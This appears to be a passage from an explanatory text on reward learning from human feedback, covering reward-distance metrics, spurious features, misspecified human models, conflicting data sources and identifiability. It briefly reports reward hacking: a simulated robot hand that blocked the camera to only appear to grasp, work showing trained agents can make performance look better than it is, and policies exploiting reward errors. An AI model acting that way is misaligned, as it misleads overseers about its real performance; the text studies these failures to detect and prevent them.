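A robot can behave well in one environment even if its learned reward is wrong, as the A, B, C example shows. It can also behave badly after the scene changes even if the reward is right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on this game can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin, even though the game rewards it for the coin.

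### Measure the distance to a known reward

In a simulation where researchers know the true reward, they can compare the learned reward with it directly, but comparing the weights is misleading. The true weights in the cup example are −0.1 and −0.75. Doubling both doesn't change the robot's behaviour, yet the doubled weights are 0.757 away from the true ones. The "be quick" reward, which makes the robot spill coffee over the keyboard, is slightly closer, at 0.750.

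EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, avoids this in two steps. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + the average of γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)

The capital letters inside the average are random states and actions. Any potential-based shaping in R cancels out, a property that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) treats as crucial for direct comparisons. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of movements:

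distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

The distance depends heavily on the choice of movements. Suppose the robot has learned to penalize lamplight instead of carrying the cup over the laptop. The distance is 0 if the lamp is on exactly when the cup is above the laptop, but 0.71 if the lamp and the cup's position vary independently.

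Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the maze wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's movements, 0.017 on random movements, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which covered more of the maze. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

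A small EPIC distance also limits how much reward the robot can lose by following the learned reward:

loss ≤ 16 × K × size of R × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

K is the largest ratio of how often the best policy for either reward makes a movement to how often that movement appears in the test data. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, their typical size is 0.5, and K is 10, the bound is informative only for distances below 0.025, because no policy can lose more than 2 ÷ (1 − γ).

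Another weakness of the standard form is that it evaluates the learned reward on random combinations of states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the reward can be inaccurate for these combinations because they lie outside the training data.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses only the outcomes that an action can actually have. One version replaces each reward with

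c(R)(s, a) = the average over next states S′ of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

where V is the long-run reward of some fixed policy, such as moving at random. It then scales both functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. The result is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. In problems with finitely many states and actions, a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees a large one.

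In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards, this version's distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates are less reliable in continuous tasks. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance was 0.90 instead of 0 between two equivalent rewards, and 1.71 instead of 2 between two opposite ones. The equivalent pair was still correctly estimated to be closer, so the estimates can rank several learned rewards, but a single estimate gives little information about whether a reward is safe to use.

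A robot's owner has no true reward to compare the learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a result is more likely to be right when several methods or datasets produce it. But methods trained in the same scenes can make the same mistake.

### Features that predict the labels by accident

In the feeding task, nearly every training run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the arm folded up and spun.

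One can find such a feature by changing one input at a time and seeing how the reward responds. The spoon's reward kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth, when it should have started to fall. Tien and colleagues plotted these responses at every step of a run, next to how much each input varied. The plots showed that spinning earned so much reward because the speeds were very high, even though the reward rose only slightly with speed.

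Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot a lot. It did not help with feeding, because the distance to the mouth is relevant and the network had used it in the wrong form. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Adding an input that indicated whether a proper scratch had happened improved performance sharply, which supports teaching a robot such features separately.

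Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not reliably fix a faulty learned reward. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6 to 60 per cent, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3 per cent.

Attaching reasons to comparisons can work better. In a newer test of ReCouPLe, Hwang and colleagues put a blue background behind the preferred runs of a pushing task and a grey one behind the others. After they swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model ranked 23 per cent of pairs correctly, while the less strict version of ReCouPLe ranked 79 per cent correctly. This version suited the task because people could have several reasons for a choice. As in the cube test, a program supplied the reasons.

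### Weights that fit only the training scene

Some rewards use the right features but give them weights that work only in the setting where the robot learned them. The learned reward had this fault in the DemPref study when the real arm would not move toward its goal. A policy shows this fault if it does well until someone moves an object, then stalls or takes a strange route even after retraining in the new scene.

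Gleave and colleagues tested whether learned rewards carry over to a changed environment by moving the wall in their maze and training new policies there. Policies trained on the true reward scored −6.6. Those trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.0, and those trained on one learned from numerical labels scored −6.3, so both learned rewards carried over. Policies trained on the two adversarial IRL rewards scored −22.7 and −29.0.

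The remedy is to collect demonstrations and judgements in several scenes, including some where the most important features conflict. This corrects only the trade-offs that appear in those scenes. If the arm had room to go around the laptop in every scene, the data contain no evidence about how close it may pass when there is no room.

### A wrong model of the person

Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose according to the Boltzmann model, discounted the early part of a run, skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. In every case, test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. The people who followed the Boltzmann model got only about 3 per cent of the questions wrong, and the learning method assumed the same model. Even so, adding more of their comparisons seemed to make the robot worse, so a correct model of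 human error is not always enough.

The Boltzmann model predicts that the owner will make most mistakes when comparing runs with similar rewards. If the owner often disagrees with the learned reward about pairs it scores far apart, or changes their mind when the same runs appear in a different order, this model of the owner is probably wrong.

Correcting it is hard because we cannot separate a person's goals from their planning errors from their behaviour alone. Suppose the owner always takes the detour. They may want to protect the laptop and plan well. The same detours fit an owner who wants to drench the laptop but always chooses the worst option by their own standards, because minimizing −R produces the same behaviour as maximizing a reward R. The detours also fit an owner who wants nothing and follows a habit.

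Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because each explanation can predict the same behaviour everywhere. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, since "choose the worst" is about as simple as "choose the best".

The robot therefore needs an assumption about people that does not come from the data. Most methods assume that people usually do what is good by their own standards. In Ghosal and colleagues' calibration, people pursued goals that the researchers had given them. This replaces part of that assumption with another, that people make the same errors when they pursue their own goals.

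### Demonstrations and judgements that conflict

Multiplying probabilities works badly when two sources confidently disagree. Suppose the demonstrations have a probability of 0.9 under "be quick", 0.001 under "avoid the laptop" and 0.05 under "avoid the window", while the comparisons have probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.05 under the same three goals. With equal priors, the robot becomes 58 per cent confident that the owner wants to avoid the window, which neither source supports.

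Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, argue that at least one source's model must be wrong in such a case, and that the robot should become less certain. To detect a conflict, fit a reward to each source separately and check how well it predicts the other source's data. Their remedy, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from those two rewards:

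1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs, with a share b from a policy for one reward and the rest from a policy for the other.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set by maximum causal entropy IRL.
4. Repeat to build up a distribution over rewards.

In the training environment, a robot that follows any reward in this distribution does at least as well as it would with the worse of the two original rewards. If both originals lead to the same behaviour on some feature, every reward in the distribution leads to that behaviour too.

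Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD in a toy kitchen with one reward for making cake and one for making avocado toast. The best plan was to make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop until the robot had more information. With MIRD, the robot usually did this, but sometimes it did nothing.

Trusting what the sources agree on is risky if both are wrong. In another test, both rewards also gave pasta a little credit, and pasta needs flour that hasn't been made into dough. If each source had overrated its favourite dish, pasta would be the right choice, but a robot using MIRD would already have used up the flour. A variant that mixes individual weights from the two rewards keeps the flour but gives the robot less guidance about what to do now. Both versions need many simulated runs and a full IRL calculation for every sample, and the researchers tried them only in this kitchen.

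### When the person or the robot sees only part of the scene

Suppose the owner watches from the side and can't tell whether the cup passes above the laptop or behind it. If they assume it passes behind, the straight path seems to have a reward of −0.5 and the detour −1. With β = 1, an owner who cares about the laptop will choose the straight path 62 per cent of the time. Each such answer is evidence for "be quick", and asking more questions while the owner watches from the same angle makes the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

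In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported that a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. They added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyzes the general problem and proves that a robot trained on such judgements can learn to make its performance look better than it is, or to waste effort on making a good impression. Modelling what the person could see sometimes reveals what they want, but in other cases the ambiguity remains. The sign of this problem is that people's ratings change when they see the same run from another angle, and the simplest remedy is to show them that view before they rate the run.

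Reward learning can also fail when the robot lacks information that the human feedback depends on. Tien and colleagues removed all information about the food from a feeding robot's state, while the comparisons still depended on it. Success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot given the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the same limited state, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

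This fault is easier to detect than an accidental feature. The reward's EPIC distance from the true one was 0.68 even on the training data, compared with 0.17 for a robot that saw everything. An owner can look for runs that seem identical in the robot's data but people rate very differently. As before, the remedy is to add a sensor or a new feature.

### Policies that exploit reward errors

All the faults described above become more serious when a policy is trained to maximise the learned reward. One warning sign is a predicted reward that rises well above that of the best runs people have approved. Another is behaviour unlike the training data, which Tien and colleagues measured by training a classifier to tell the two apart. By this measure, the feeding robot that could not see the food strayed about ten times as far from the data as the one that could.

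They then subtracted a penalty for straying, but this made the robot worse because the policy exploited errors in the classifier too. They also alternated between training the policy and collecting new comparisons for 50 rounds. Test error stayed very low, but the robot still behaved poorly. Ibarz and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons did reduce exploitation in Atari games. New comparisons are therefore worth collecting, but the owner still has to watch the final policy.

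### Rewards that unlimited data cannot tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data of several kinds. These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person, including β.

| Unlimited data | Reward functions that still fit |
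|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | All those with the same best actions in the states that the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Those that differ by potential-based shaping, in how they divide reward among an action's possible outcomes, or in movements the person can never reach |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole runs | Those that differ by shaping with the same potential at every starting point, or in unreachable movements |
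| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of stretches of any length | Those that differ only in impossible movements |

As with the Atari clips, a perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order of the outcomes, which may not be enough to choose the best action. Suppose the arm can take a 10-second detour, worth −1, or a 5-second shortcut that has a one in five chance of spending two seconds above the laptop. With the true weights, the shortcut scores −0.5 if the arm avoids the laptop and −2 if it crosses it. The average is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.8, so the arm should take the shortcut. If the laptop penalty is three times as large, crossing scores −5 and the shortcut averages −1.4, so the arm should take the detour. Both sets of weights rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the judge's comparisons would be the same under either.

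Both functions rank the clean shortcut first, the detour second and the crossing last, so an owner who never errs gives the same answers under both. An owner's errors would make it possible to distinguish the two functions, because an owner with β = 1 would prefer the crossing to the detour 27 per cent of the time under the true weights and 2 per cent under the larger penalty.

The ambiguity about an action's outcomes matters when the environment changes. Suppose carrying an open cup quickly spills it half the time. A penalty of 2 for each spill and a penalty of 1 for each quick movement both average 1 per quick movement, so demonstrations can't show which is correct. If a lid cuts spills to one in ten, the averages become 0.2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that where outcomes have changed, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can imply any values for the affected actions.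 This result applies only if the reward can depend on the next state, since simpler rewards rule out this particular ambiguity.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Most methods return one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead keep every reward that satisfies all the feedback, and choose the behaviour whose worst possible loss is smallest:

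choice = the x that minimizes the largest loss(R, x) over all remaining R

If "be quick" and "be quick and avoid the laptop" both remain possible rewards, the straight path could lose 1 compared with the best path, while the ten-second detour could lose at most 0.5. The robot therefore takes the detour, and the owner can use this maximum loss of 0.5 to decide whether another question is worthwhile.

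In a small road example, Lazzati and Metelli predicted how strongly a simulated person preferred one policy to another. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82. A prediction from an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have been off by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

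Rob-ReL treats each comparison as a strict constraint on the reward, so one mistaken answer can rule out the true reward. If sources conflict, there may be no reward that satisfies them all. The method suits high-stakes tasks where people answer carefully, but a Bayesian method handles occasional mistakes better.

### What a second source of data removes

Combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone, provided each rules out some rewards that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment. If an owner has already given both demonstrations and judgements in one room, giving them in a second room may therefore reduce the ambiguity more than adding a third kind of feedback in the first.

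| Limit | Effect of adding judgements to demonstrations | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations never involved the laptop | Removed, if the owner judges a run that crosses it | |
| The demonstrator's hand was unsteady | Much reduced, because judging doesn't require steering | |
| The lamp is on whenever the laptop is in the way | Left, unless the judged runs separate the two | Varied scenes, or reasons for the choices |
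| Goals and planning errors explain the same behaviour | Left, because judgements are behaviour too | An assumption about how people err |
| Actions have different outcomes in the new environment | Mostly left | Data from several environments |
| The owner can't see the mistake | Left, and the judgements may reinforce it | Another view of the run |
| The robot can't measure what the owner cares about | Left | A sensor or a new feature |
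| A new policy finds errors in the reward | Reduced at best, and only while judging continues | Watching the final policy |
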